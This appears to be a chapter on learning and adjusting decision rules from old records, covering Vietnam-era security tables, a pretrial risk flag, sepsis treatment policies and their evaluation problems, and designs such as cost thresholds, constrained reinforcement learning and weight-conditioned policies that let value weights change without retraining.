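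The method picks the tables with the largest expected gain among those that hold the expected share of regions made worse off at or below ε. The researchers also kept the four-step structure and required every table to be monotonic, meaning that a better input can never lower the output. For example, an improvement in public health could not make a region look less secure.

The cap is there because a new rule can do well on average and still make some people worse off. In an example from the paper, two new rules both have an average gain of 1 unit, but with one rule everyone gains 1 unit, while with the other half the population gains 4 and the rest lose 2.

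The cap limits the total risk across all regions. A region that keeps its old score adds nothing to the total, and a region whose new score has a 50% chance of being worse adds 0.5. With 1,954 regions and ε at 0.1, the total can be at most about 195. The method could change every region's score at a 10% risk each, or about 390 scores at a 50% risk each.

Caution can greatly reduce the expected gain. Suppose two groups of equal size go untreated under the old rule. In the first, the estimated gain from treatment is 10 with a standard deviation of 10, so the chance of harm is 16%. In the second, the estimated gain is 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the chance of harm is below 0.1%. Treating everyone has an expected gain of 5.5 per person, but an expected 8% of people would be in a group that is worse off. With a cap of ε = 5%, the rule can treat only the second group, and the expected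 gain falls to 0.5. Choosing ε is therefore a value judgment. The cap also doesn't distinguish slight losses from severe ones, although a severe loss does reduce the expected gain.

When data are scarce or noisy, the cap can also improve the average outcome. In simulations with 50 to 500 cases, Jia and colleagues found that a cap of around 0.05 often gave a better average outcome than no cap. The cap kept the old rule wherever the evidence for a change was weak, much as shrinking towards equal weights protects a regression fitted to a small sample. Those simulations had overlap, and in others without overlap, models that extrapolated further generally produced rules that harmed more groups.

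### What the learned tables changed

The researchers first relearned only the final table, which combines the military, political and socioeconomic scores. With ε at 0.1 and regional safety as the outcome, the new table generally gave higher security scores than the old one, so the old tables had rated regions as less secure than they turned out to be. Higher scores would probably have meant fewer air strikes. The old tables had also put too much weight on military factors, and the new table gave less weight to the military score and more to the socioeconomic one.

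Then they relearned both tables at every level. There are 5¹⁵⁰ ways to fill in the two tables, too many to check, so they ran a random search 2,000 times over monotonic tables and kept the best result. Social and economic sub-scores gained importance for all three outcomes, most when the aim was to improve the economy. When the aim was to improve the economy or civic society, enemy military activity and presence lost a lot of importance, though local self-defence forces and law enforcement gained some.

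The political sub-scores had no single best weight. Their importance hardly changed when the aim was regional safety, generally fell when it was the economy, and rose when it was civic society. The data were the same each time, so the differences came from the objective. Someone had to decide which outcome mattered before the computer could learn any weights. None of the three objectives included the military value of a strike, and including it might have produced different tables. A learned model of proportionality would depend on its objective in the same way.

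All of these gains are estimates, because nobody ever used the new tables. The estimates assume that one region's score did not affect its neighbours, which is doubtful in a war where fighters can move. They also assume that commanders would have reacted to each score as they did in 1969. If most scores had risen, commanders with the same number of aircraft might have started bombing regions with higher scores.

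The direction of the changes is better supported than their size. The more the researchers assumed that effects carry over between dissimilar regions, the more the security scores rose. The weight moved from military to socioeconomic factors under every setting they tried. Higher scores also fit Dell and Querubin's finding that the strikes backfired, but the two studies share their outcome data, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

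### Planning for the worst case with a pretrial flag

Ben-Michael and colleagues had earlier taken a more cautious approach to a points table from the American courts. The Public Safety Assessment helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide on what terms to release people who are awaiting trial. One part of it flags people at higher risk of committing a new violent crime, using these points:

| Risk factor | Points |
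|---|---|
| Current violent offence, aged over 20 | 2 |
| Current violent offence, aged 20 or under | 3 |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | 1 |
| Prior conviction | 1 |
| One or two prior violent convictions | 1 |
| Three or more prior violent convictions | 2 |

A total of 4 or more points triggers the flag. The data came from a trial of 1,891 first arrests, in which a judge saw the assessment in 948 cases chosen at random. A new violent crime followed in 109 of the 1,891 cases. The trial shows what difference the assessment made at each points total, but it did not randomise the flag itself. The points total still determined the flag, so no total had both flagged and unflagged cases.

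The method chooses the rule δ that will

maximise [ the minimum of *V*(δ, *m*) over all *m* in *M* ]

Here *m* is one possible account of how flags affect outcomes, *M* is the set of all accounts that fit the data and a stated assumption, and *V*(δ, *m*) is the expected benefit of rule δ if *m* is true. For each candidate rule, the computer finds the account in *M* under which the rule does worst, then picks the rule with the best worst-case benefit. The records already show how well the old rule performs. If no other rule beats it in the worst case, the computer keeps the old rule.

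One could assume a limit on how much a flag's effect can change between neighbouring totals. Suppose a flag reduces new violent crime by 10 percentage points among people with a total of 4, and the effect can change by at most 3 percentage points with each step. The reduction must then be between 7 and 13 points at a total of 3, and between 1 and 19 at a total of 1. At a total of 0, the range is −2 to 22, so a flag might increase crime. If flags had no other drawbacks, the method would extend them down to a total of 1 but not to 0.

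For the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues set the limit at three times the largest jump between neighbouring estimates. Without a flag, the estimates hardly varied, so the limit was 4.7 percentage points per step. With a flag, the estimates jumped sharply between totals of 5 and 6, so the limit was 130 percentage points, which ruled out almost nothing. They could therefore use the data to judge removing flags, but not adding them.

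The result depended on the value weights. If a new violent crime counted between 1 and 11 times as much as a flag, the method raised the threshold from 4 to 6, which cut the number of flags by 95%. If it counted 11 times as much or more, the method kept the threshold at 4. A break-even point of 11 implies that, in the worst case, removing the flags could lead to about one more violent crime for every 11 people no longer flagged.

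The researchers also let the points change while keeping the threshold at 4, this time assuming that each factor has a separate effect. When a violent crime counted the same as a flag, prior violent convictions received no points. As violent crimes counted for more, the points moved back towards their original values, and they matched them when a violent crime counted 5 times as much as a flag.

A flag matters mainly through its effect on the judge's decision. When the researchers assigned the cost to the judge requiring cash bail, they found no change that was safe at any useful level of confidence. The assessment had little effect on judges' decisions or defendants' behaviour, so the data could not show which rules were better. The table that recommends bail or release also stayed the same. The case for a higher threshold therefore depends on assigning a cost to the flag itself.

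The worst-case method guarantees, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, that the new rule is no worse than the old one on average, but some groups can still lose. The cap used for the Vietnam tables limits how many groups are likely to lose, but it relies on the model's probabilities being about right. The worst-case guarantee also fails if the truth lies outside *M*, and without overlap the data cannot fully test that. The method's caution can also limit the improvement. In an artificial example where the best possible rule would have improved outcomes by 4.2%, the worst-case rule improved them by 2.5%.

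### The AI Clinician

Both of these projects kept the form of the old rule, so an official could compare the new numbers with the old ones. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents a learned policy that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*.

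The system came from reinforcement learning, in which a computer looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, explain the main choices. The policy sorts patients into 750 states by their condition and makes a new recommendation every four hours. The reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days, and total returns range from –100 to +100. From intensive care records, the researchers estimated how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment. The value of action *a* in state *s* is then

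*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [reward + γ*V*(*s′*)]

where the sum covers every possible next state *s′*, *V*(*s′*) is the value of being in that state, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The computer calculates these values for a starting policy, switches each state to its best action, and repeats until no switch helps.

Komorowski and colleagues reported in 2018 that the policy's choices had a reliably higher estimated value than those of clinicians. In a large separate group of patients, they also found that mortality was lowest where the clinicians' doses happened to match the policy's.

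Unlike a fixed rule's records, doctors' records have some overlap, because doctors treat similar patients differently. But a doctor may also respond to something nobody wrote down, whereas a fixed rule acts only on recorded inputs. If doctors give more drugs to patients who look worse than their charts suggest, the drugs will appear to cause deaths.

### Objections to judging a policy from old records

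Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tested a similar sepsis policy on data from 19,275 patients. The team included Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician. Their policy chose among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.

To estimate how a new policy would have performed, researchers usually reweight the old patients. Each patient's weight is the product, over all their decisions, of

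(probability that the new policy makes that decision) / (probability that doctors make it)

If the new policy always recommends a single action, one mismatch with the doctor's decisions makes a patient's whole weight zero. If doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time, a patient with 4 decisions has a 24% chance of counting, and a patient with 13 has a 1% chance. In Gottesman and colleagues' test group of 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 counted. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for the whole group, so they were also unusual.

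When the researchers used the same method to evaluate a policy of never giving either treatment, that policy absurdly appeared to beat all the others, because the only patients whose care matched it were those whom doctors had judged well enough to go without. Another method, which simulates outcomes from the fitted model, put the learned policy's value at about 70 on a scale where the doctors' policy scored about 30. With stays of the usual length, even a policy under which nobody died would score only about 51.

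Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's, but Gottesman and colleagues found much the same pattern for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the policies' doses were small, so the patients whose doses differed most from the recommended ones were mainly very sick. The lower mortality is therefore weak evidence that the AI Clinician's doses were better.

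Some of the learned policies' recommendations were dangerous, because they tended towards minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the policies ended up recommending an option that almost nobody had tried. The recommendations also depended heavily on how patients were sorted into states. When the researchers sorted patients into 100 states several times from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched on only 26% of treatments.

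Jeter and colleagues also criticised the AI Clinician. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues argued that a bias towards healthy patients could not explain their results. Such a bias would favour giving no drugs, but the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors and less fluid than doctors gave. They had also excluded rare treatments, and in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237 states, almost a third, at most 5% had received it, so the problem of small numbers remains. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that little can be inferred where the policy and the doctors differ, and described the system as a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready for patients.

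Jeter and colleagues had also questioned the reward, pointing to blood pressure as a shorter-term goal. Komorowski and colleagues replied that treatments which improve blood pressure or urine output can reduce long-term survival. A 90-day reward avoids this problem, but it makes each decision harder to judge because one outcome reflects many treatments.

Gottesman and colleagues recommended more modest aims. A learned policy should stay close to what doctors already do and choose only among treatments with enough data. It can also offer several reasonable options instead of one, so that more past patients can be included in the evaluation. Researchers should report how many patients actually contribute to the estimate, and clinicians should check the states and the reward as well as the final recommendations.

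### Later evidence on learned treatment policies

Yu and Huang (2023) still called the evaluation problem severe in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, and proposed new methods for both the reward and the final test. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reported a similar difficulty with a learned policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke. It used the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², which is the number of equally weighted patients that would give about as much information as the weighted ones. For one version of the policy, 44,894 patients from a large registry had an effective sample size of only 93.6.

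*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studies a different sepsis model. The model finds similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under each of 12 treatment plans and recommends the plan with the lowest risk. On 6,928 patients whose data were not used to train the model, its recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions under the reweighting method (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61).

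The model did worse in complex cases than that average suggests. Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, its recommendations scored 2.98 points below the doctors' decisions. Among those with a wide range of reasonable treatments, they scored 1.43 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant, but in both groups the model did significantly worse relative to the doctors than it did among other patients. Severity of illness did not explain the drop, since the model did about as well for the most severely ill patients as for everyone else. These estimates come from old records, so the objections to reweighting apply to them too.

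The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex written cases each. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the model, they did so 56.3% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time.

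Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a treatment one step away from it, and those nearby treatments were far more likely to be optimal than ones further away. But physicians who saw a recommendation were also more likely to choose that exact treatment than unaided physicians were (26.8% compared with 8.0%), and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Physicians given a list of treatments to avoid made optimal decisions 42.9% of the time, less often than those given a single recommendation.

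The experiment shows that the quality of a policy's recommendations may not reliably predict the quality of the decisions people make with them. It measured agreement with experts on written cases, so it does not show whether more patients would survive. A hospital considering such a system should test its doctors with and without the advice, and report the complex cases separately.

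## Building a system whose rules can be changed without retraining

The AI Clinician's value weights came from a reward that its developers chose before training, so a hospital that disagreed with the reward would have to train a new policy. In several designs, the learned part of the system predicts outcomes or estimates each kind of harm separately. A rule outside the learned part turns those estimates into a recommendation, and people can change that rule without retraining.

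### Predicting first and applying costs afterwards

In the simplest design, a model outputs a probability *p* and one line of arithmetic does the rest. If C is the cost of each kind of mistake, treating has the smaller expected loss when

(1 − *p*) × C(false alarm) < *p* × C(miss)

Adding *p* × C(false alarm) to both sides gives C(false alarm) < *p* × (C(false alarm) + C(miss)), so the threshold is

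*p*\* = C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients in three risk groups, and a false alarm always adds a loss of 1 unit. The last three columns show the expected loss per patient.

| Patients | Risk | Treated | Untreated, miss costs 9 | Untreated, miss costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5% | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 15% | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 40% | 0.60 | 3.60 | 1.60 |

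With risk weights of 1:9, the threshold is 0.10 and the clinic treats 400 patients. If a committee changes the weights to 1:4, the threshold rises to 0.20 and the clinic treats 100. Someone only has to edit one number, and the model stays the same.

A policy that learned only to output "treat" or "do not treat" under the old risk weights would still treat 400 patients. For the 300 patients at 15% risk, treatment now has an expected loss of 255 units, compared with 180 for no treatment, so the outdated policy adds 75 units of expected loss. The clinic can't correct the policy from its outputs, because it gives the same output, "treat", for these patients and for those at 40% risk.

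The formula assumes that correct decisions cause no harm. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version that compares treating with not treating, separately for healthy and sick patients. If side effects also cause 1 unit of harm in patients who need the treatment, a miss that causes 9 units is only 8 units worse than treating, and the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.11.

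Developers often build the risk weights into training instead, by making each miss count for more in the loss that the model minimises. This ties the model to one weighting and can make it perform worse even by that weighting. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to read chest X-rays, with pneumonia counting 99 times as much as any other finding. They also trained the same kind of network without weights and adjusted its probabilities afterwards. The second method did 7% better on the weighted loss itself, on average over five runs, and its final classifications scored 0.309 on the researchers' measure of usefulness, compared with 0.292 for the first method.

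The researchers made seven such comparisons, five on X-rays and two on photographs. Adjusting afterwards gave the lower average loss in all seven. The final classifications were better in five and equally good in the other two, though some of the gains were tiny.

Autor and colleagues attribute the result to how the weights change the model's best output. For a patient whose true risk is *q*, a 99:1 weighting makes that output 99*q* / (99*q* + 1 − *q*). The best output is therefore 92% for a patient at 10% risk and 99% for one at 50%. Because these outputs are so close, training does little to teach the model to distinguish the two patients. The effect reverses at extreme probabilities, and Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might do better on some very easy tasks.

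### When the probabilities are wrong

This design depends on calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 15% of the patients who receive a prediction of 15% go on to have the outcome. Perez-Lebel and colleagues calculate the price of an error. When the predicted risk falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the extra expected loss per patient is

(C(false alarm) + C(miss)) × |true risk − *p*\*|

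Suppose the model predicts 25% for the 300 patients whose true risk is 15%. At the old threshold of 0.10, the error is harmless because the clinic should treat them anyway. When the threshold rises to 0.20, the clinic treats them by mistake and loses an extra 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 units per patient. The total loss is 75 units, the same as under the policy that had no probabilities.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a model for a single cost ratio needs accurate probabilities only at the threshold for that ratio. Such a model can therefore make all the right decisions under the old costs and start failing when the costs change. If the cost ratio will change, the model needs accurate probabilities at every threshold someone might choose, so those are the thresholds to test.

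Recalibration can fix errors of this kind, but it corrects only the average risk among patients who receive the same prediction. The 300 patients might be 150 at 5% risk and 150 at 25%, all with a prediction of 15%. The prediction matches the observed frequency, yet at a threshold of 0.20 the clinic fails to treat the 150 patients at 25% risk, which adds 37.5 units of loss. Only a model that can separate the two groups will help. In tests on 14 hate-speech datasets, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that the usual measures of calibration error hardly predicted how much recalibration would improve decisions, since many errors don't change which side of the threshold a prediction falls on.

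A single threshold also forces a decision on every case. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) objects that this leaves no way to abstain when a prediction is too uncertain. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses two thresholds, with human review for the cases in between. If review is worth using at all, the thresholds are

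lower threshold = C(review) / C(miss)

upper threshold = 1 − C(review) / C(false alarm)

In a heart failure example, the system decides "no" when the estimated risk is below 5%, decides "yes" when it is 80% or higher, and refers all other cases to a reviewer. Weights of 1 for a review, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss would produce those thresholds. If a staff shortage doubled the weight for a review, the thresholds would move to 10% and 60%, again without retraining. The formulas assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Real reviewers do, so a hospital should refer fewer cases than the formulas suggest.

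### Limits and penalties

Some rules set a limit rather than a penalty. Suppose the clinic uses risk weights of 1:9 and can treat 400 patients. A designer could represent the limit as a penalty for each treatment. Without a penalty, treatment reduces the expected loss by 3.0 units for a patient at 40% risk and by 0.5 for one at 15%. With a penalty of 0.3, treatment still reduces the expected loss for both groups, so the system treats 400 patients and meets the limit.

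If the limit then falls to 250, the same penalty still produces 400 treatments, which is 150 too many. Raising the penalty above 0.5 cuts the number to 100 and leaves 150 places empty. A system that takes the limit as an input treats the 100 patients at highest risk and then 150 of the next group, which fills all 250 places.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that this problem is general, because a penalty sets how heavily harm counts against other goals and only indirectly determines how much harm results. In deep learning, finding a penalty that gives the right level can take many full training runs. In one example, a network had to work with half its connections removed, and finding the right penalty took seven runs, while a method that used the limit directly took one.

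In another test, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 penalties covering six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. Of the penalty-trained models that met the target, the one closest to 70% was 74% accurate. A model trained with the 70% minimum as a constraint also met the target and was 84% accurate. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty.

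The direct method, called Lagrangian training, adjusts the penalty as the model learns:

new penalty = old penalty + step size × (current harm − limit), but never below zero

The penalty rises while the model breaches the limit and falls while the model is within it. A fixed penalty is the special case where the step size is zero.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that limits make it easier to hold people accountable than penalties do. Everyone can see what a hospital has done if it relaxes a limit from five injuries a month to eight, but an engineer who lowers a penalty from 3 to 2 may cause the same effect with a change that looks like routine tuning. The researchers accept that penalties suit mild preferences with no natural cut-off, and that a model which meets a limit on its training data may break it on new cases.

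*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a limit of zero on events that must never happen, such as a self-driving car accident, because any positive limit sets an arbitrary level of acceptable risk. This can work for a machine that can stop safely. In medicine, treating and not treating can both cause harm, so a limit of zero might rule out every option, and someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable.

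### Changing a limit after training

A limit that enters only during training is as fixed in the finished system as a penalty. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it at the time of use instead. From old records, they train one policy to get the most benefit and another to do the least harm, along with estimates of the future benefit and harm of each action. At every step, the system does the following:

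1. Take the action that each policy proposes.
2. Discard any action for which the harm so far plus the expected future harm would exceed the limit.
3. Choose the remaining action with the most expected benefit, or the least harmful action if none remains.

Suppose the limit is 10 units and the system has already used 4. An action with 7 units of expected future harm fails the check, and one with 5 passes. If a new rule raises the limit to 12, both pass, and the system takes whichever offers more benefit.

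The researchers tested this on 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. The better version stayed within the original limits, 40 for most tasks and 80 for the harder ones, on 33 tasks. It did equally well at half those limits, but succeeded on only 28 tasks at a quarter and 18 at an eighth. Its mathematical guarantee assumes exact estimates of future harm, and a tight limit leaves less room for error. The tightest limits were also lower than the ones other researchers had designed the tasks for. A rival method that takes the limit as an input did worse at every level, dropping from 25 tasks to 11 as the limits tightened.

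Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* why that kind of method can fail. It learns from old records which actions tended to precede a given total benefit and total harm, and the user then asks for the totals they want. If α is the lowest chance that the old policy would have produced the requested combination, the maximum gap between request and result grows in proportion to 1/α + 2. When α falls from 10% to 1%, this factor rises from 12 to 102. Asking for high benefit with very little harm therefore works badly if such cases are rare in the records. The same lack of overlap makes it hard to judge a new treatment policy. Bai and colleagues reduce the problem by giving more weight in training to the records with good combinations.

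Policies trained to respect safety limits can also break them on new patients. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a diabetes simulation in which this happened. It proposes a "shield", a separate component that makes an already trained policy less likely to choose actions that would use up the remaining allowance of harm. The shield also relies on learned estimates of future harm, so it needs its own test on new patients.

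### Keeping a separate total for each harm

A threshold works for a single decision, but in a course of treatment, today's dose affects the patient's condition and options tomorrow, so the system has to compare the long-run results of each action. A single reward, like the one for the policy on low blood pressure during surgery, combines the harms into one number. A vector reward keeps a separate score for each harm or benefit, and the system uses the value weights to combine the scores only when it has to choose an action.

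Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use this separation to reuse what a system has already learned. Suppose the reward at each step is a weighted sum φ · **w**, where φ lists the measured features of the step, such as minutes of low blood pressure, and **w** lists their weights. The successor features of action *a* in state *s* are the expected totals of those features if the system takes that action and then follows policy π:

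ψ(*s*, *a*) = expected value of (φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …)

Here γ is the discount on later steps. The value of the action under any weights **w** is ψ(*s*, *a*) · **w**, so when the weights change, the system only has to redo that multiplication.

For example, extra fluid might lead to an expected 2 hours of low blood pressure and 3 hours of breathing difficulty, while a vasopressor might lead to 5 hours of low blood pressure and 1 hour of breathing difficulty. If both harms count equally, fluid is better, with a total of 5 compared with 6 for the vasopressor. If breathing difficulty counts three times as much, the vasopressor is better, with a total of 8 compared with 11 for fluid.

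These totals are correct only if the system follows an existing policy after the first action, and that policy may suit the old weights. Barreto and colleagues therefore store several policies and choose the action with the best total under any of them. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) states the guarantee that the combined policy does at least as well as every stored one under the new weights. It may still do worse than a policy trained for the new weights, especially if none of the stored policies is close to what the new rule requires.

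The method also assumes that actions have the same effects as before, so it can handle a rule change but not a change in how patients respond to treatment. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) extend the idea to safety costs. When the costs change, they retrain only one matrix of weights from examples and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

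### Policies that take the weights as an input

A weight-conditioned policy learns to act under many different weights, and the user supplies the weights after training. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe a typical training loop:

1. Draw a random set of weights that are at least zero and add up to 1.
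2. Give the policy these weights along with the current state, and let it act for one episode.
3. Record a separate reward for each objective.
4. Multiply the estimated gains on each objective by the weights, add them up, and adjust the policy to make actions with a high total more likely.
5. Draw new weights and repeat.

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the aim as maximising

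the average over **w** of the expected value of **w** · (**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …)

where **r** is the list of rewards at each step. They also learn the rewards themselves from comparisons. A teacher looks at two short stretches of behaviour and judges which is better under a stated set of weights. On an energy management task and a simulated highway, policies trained on these learned rewards outperformed policies trained on the true ones.

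A single network that serves every set of weights may behave similarly for all of them. In *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second network that takes the weights as input and generates the policy's parameters, so that different weights can produce quite different policies. Training this second network was unstable, so they blend its output with parameters shared across all weights.

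### What linear weights cannot express

All these methods multiply each objective by a weight and add up the results, which rules out some reasonable choices. Suppose a ward can follow one of three treatment plans:

| Plan | Extra recoveries | Kidney injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 6 |
| C | 50 | 2 |

All three plans are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no plan beats another on one criterion while at least matching it on the other. But no weight on injuries makes B the best. If an injury counts as much as 6.25 recoveries, A and C both score 37.5 and B scores 32.5. A scores highest at lower injury weights and C at higher ones. A limit of six injuries selects B.

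If each ward chose between A and C by tossing a coin, the average would be 75 recoveries and 6 injuries, which beats B and satisfies a limit on the average. But this policy would break a limit that applied to every ward, because half the wards would have 10 injuries.

Linear weights also can't enforce a strict priority. If an injury counts as much as 100 recoveries, the system will prefer a plan with one more injury when it also has 101 more recoveries. Under a rule that puts avoiding injuries first, the system would reject that plan however many recoveries it offered. A designer who wants such a rule can have the system keep only the options with the fewest injuries, then pick the one with the most recoveries.

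### Testing whether the weights have any effect

A system that takes weights as an input may not respond to them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues showed that the standard scores for multi-objective systems can miss this. The most common score, hypervolume, measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a system's results match or beat, starting from a poor reference point. Another, expected utility, finds the best of all the system's results for each of many sets of weights, then averages the values of those best results.

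Both scores depend only on the set of results, not on which weights produced each result. Suppose one system follows plan C when the user puts most weight on avoiding injuries, and plan A when the user puts most weight on recoveries. A second system mistakenly does the opposite. Both produce the set {A, C}, so they get identical scores, although the second would be dangerous.

The researchers propose testing each objective with a rank correlation. The tester runs the system under many sets of weights, ranks the runs by the weight on one objective, ranks them again by how well the system did on that objective, and correlates the two rankings. A value of 1 means that more weight always brought a better result, and −1 means that it always brought a worse one. Without ties, Spearman's version of the measure is

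ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For example, five runs with rising weights might score 2, 3, 5, 4 and 9 on an objective. The third and fourth runs are each one rank out of place, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ is 0.9.

The experiments used three video games: Tetris, a multiplayer version of Snake, and a team battle game. The researchers compared a weight-conditioned agent with an agent that had no input for weights. They trained 30 copies of each, kept the best of each, and ran it with 30 sets of weights.

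| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary agent | Hypervolume, weight-conditioned agent | Rank correlation for each objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | clearing lines .87, dropping pieces fast .73, rotating pieces .70 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | avoiding collisions .96, eating food −.16, eating remains −.66 |
| Team battle | 1.33 | 0.37 | gaining experience .74, staying alive .52, destroying towers .06 |

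In two of the three games, the agent that could not respond to weights had both the higher hypervolume and the higher expected utility. A buyer who relied on either score in those games would have chosen a system whose behaviour nobody could adjust.

The weight-conditioned agent was only partly controllable. In Tetris, all three weights worked. In the team battle, the weight on towers had no clear effect, and in Snake, raising the weight on eating other snakes' remains made the agent eat less of them. The researchers suspect that the reward was badly designed. The reward for eating remains was a tenth of the reward for eating food and a hundredth of the size of the collision penalty, so equal weights did not give the objectives equal influence.

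The test is also limited because it measures the order of the results and not their size. If injuries fell only from 10.0 to 9.9 as the weight on them rose from 0 to 1, the correlation could still be perfect. Plotting the amount of harm against the weight would show how small the change was. In the plots for the games, some objectives stopped improving beyond a certain weight.

The study covers one training method and agents that each took less than 20 minutes to train, so it does not show how often larger systems have the same fault. It still weakens other evidence in the field. For instance, Liu and colleagues judged their design by hypervolume and by how closely spaced its results were, but neither measure shows whether the policies follow their weights. The same kind of test would suit a language model that receives a cost ratio or a new guideline in its instructions.

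### Choosing a design

| Design | What people can change after training | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and threshold | Cost ratio, number of people treated | Accurate probabilities at every likely threshold |
| Two thresholds with review | The same, and the cost of a review | Reviewers with time and skill |
| Filter with a limit | The limit on total harm | Accurate estimates of future harm |
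| Successor features | Weights on the measured harms | A varied set of stored policies, unchanged effects of actions |
| Weight-conditioned policy | Weights on the measured harms | Training over many weights, a controllability test for each objective |

For alarms, triage and most diagnoses, a probability and a threshold are enough. This design takes little work to build, anyone can check the arithmetic, and the X-ray experiments suggest that it need not reduce accuracy. Separate thresholds become inadequate when one action changes the options for the next, as with repeated doses of a drug. If the rule is a limit, a filter follows the rule's wording most closely. Successor features suit a builder who already has several good policies and expects the weights to move between those the policies were trained for. A weight-conditioned policy takes longer to train and test, but this is justified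 if users will change the weights often and over a wide range. If a rule changes once in five years, retraining an ordinary policy may be less work.

None of these designs can apply a rule about something the system never measured. Suppose a hospital's dosing system tracks low blood pressure and kidney injury, and a new guideline adds delirium to the harms doctors should avoid. The system has no estimate of delirium to multiply by a weight or compare with a limit. If the old records mention delirium, the builder can train and add a new predictor. If they don't, the hospital has to start recording it and wait for enough cases.

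*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that some guarantees still hold when a new reward is not a weighted sum of the existing features. These guarantees help if the existing features closely track the new harm. For example, if delirium depends on sedatives but the system records only fluids and blood pressure, the guarantee will be too loose to be useful.

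A new treatment causes a similar problem, because the old records contain no patients who received it. So does a new definition of an outcome. For example, a model that predicts kidney injury within three days can't estimate how many patients will develop it within seven. Builders can prepare for some of these changes by recording more kinds of harm than the current rule uses, and by storing the date and severity of each event instead of a single yes or no.

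## Setting weights when people disagree about them

When a system takes its value weights as an input, someone has to supply them, and the parties to a dispute supply different ones. Sometimes they can agree on a decision anyway, as people in Denver did in the 1970s.

### The Denver police bullet

In 1974 Denver's police chief proposed switching the force's handguns from round-nosed to hollow-point bullets, because a person hit by the old bullet could too often still shoot back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-point bullets were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused far worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets, which left policymakers judging ballistics and the experts judging policy.

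Dawes describes how Hammond and Adelman (1976) separated the two questions. They asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the policymakers named three criteria: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury and the probability of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each criterion. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet identified this way was more effective than the standard one and less likely to cause injury or threaten bystanders. It was also less likely to cause injury than the chief's choice. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

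The ratings had already narrowed the choice to eight bullets before anyone applied the equal weights. Those eight formed the Pareto frontier, and Dawes points out that any weighting would have picked one of them. The chosen bullet also beat the standard one on every criterion, so both sides gained something by agreeing. The equal weights mainly gave them a way to choose among the eight without too obviously favouring either side.

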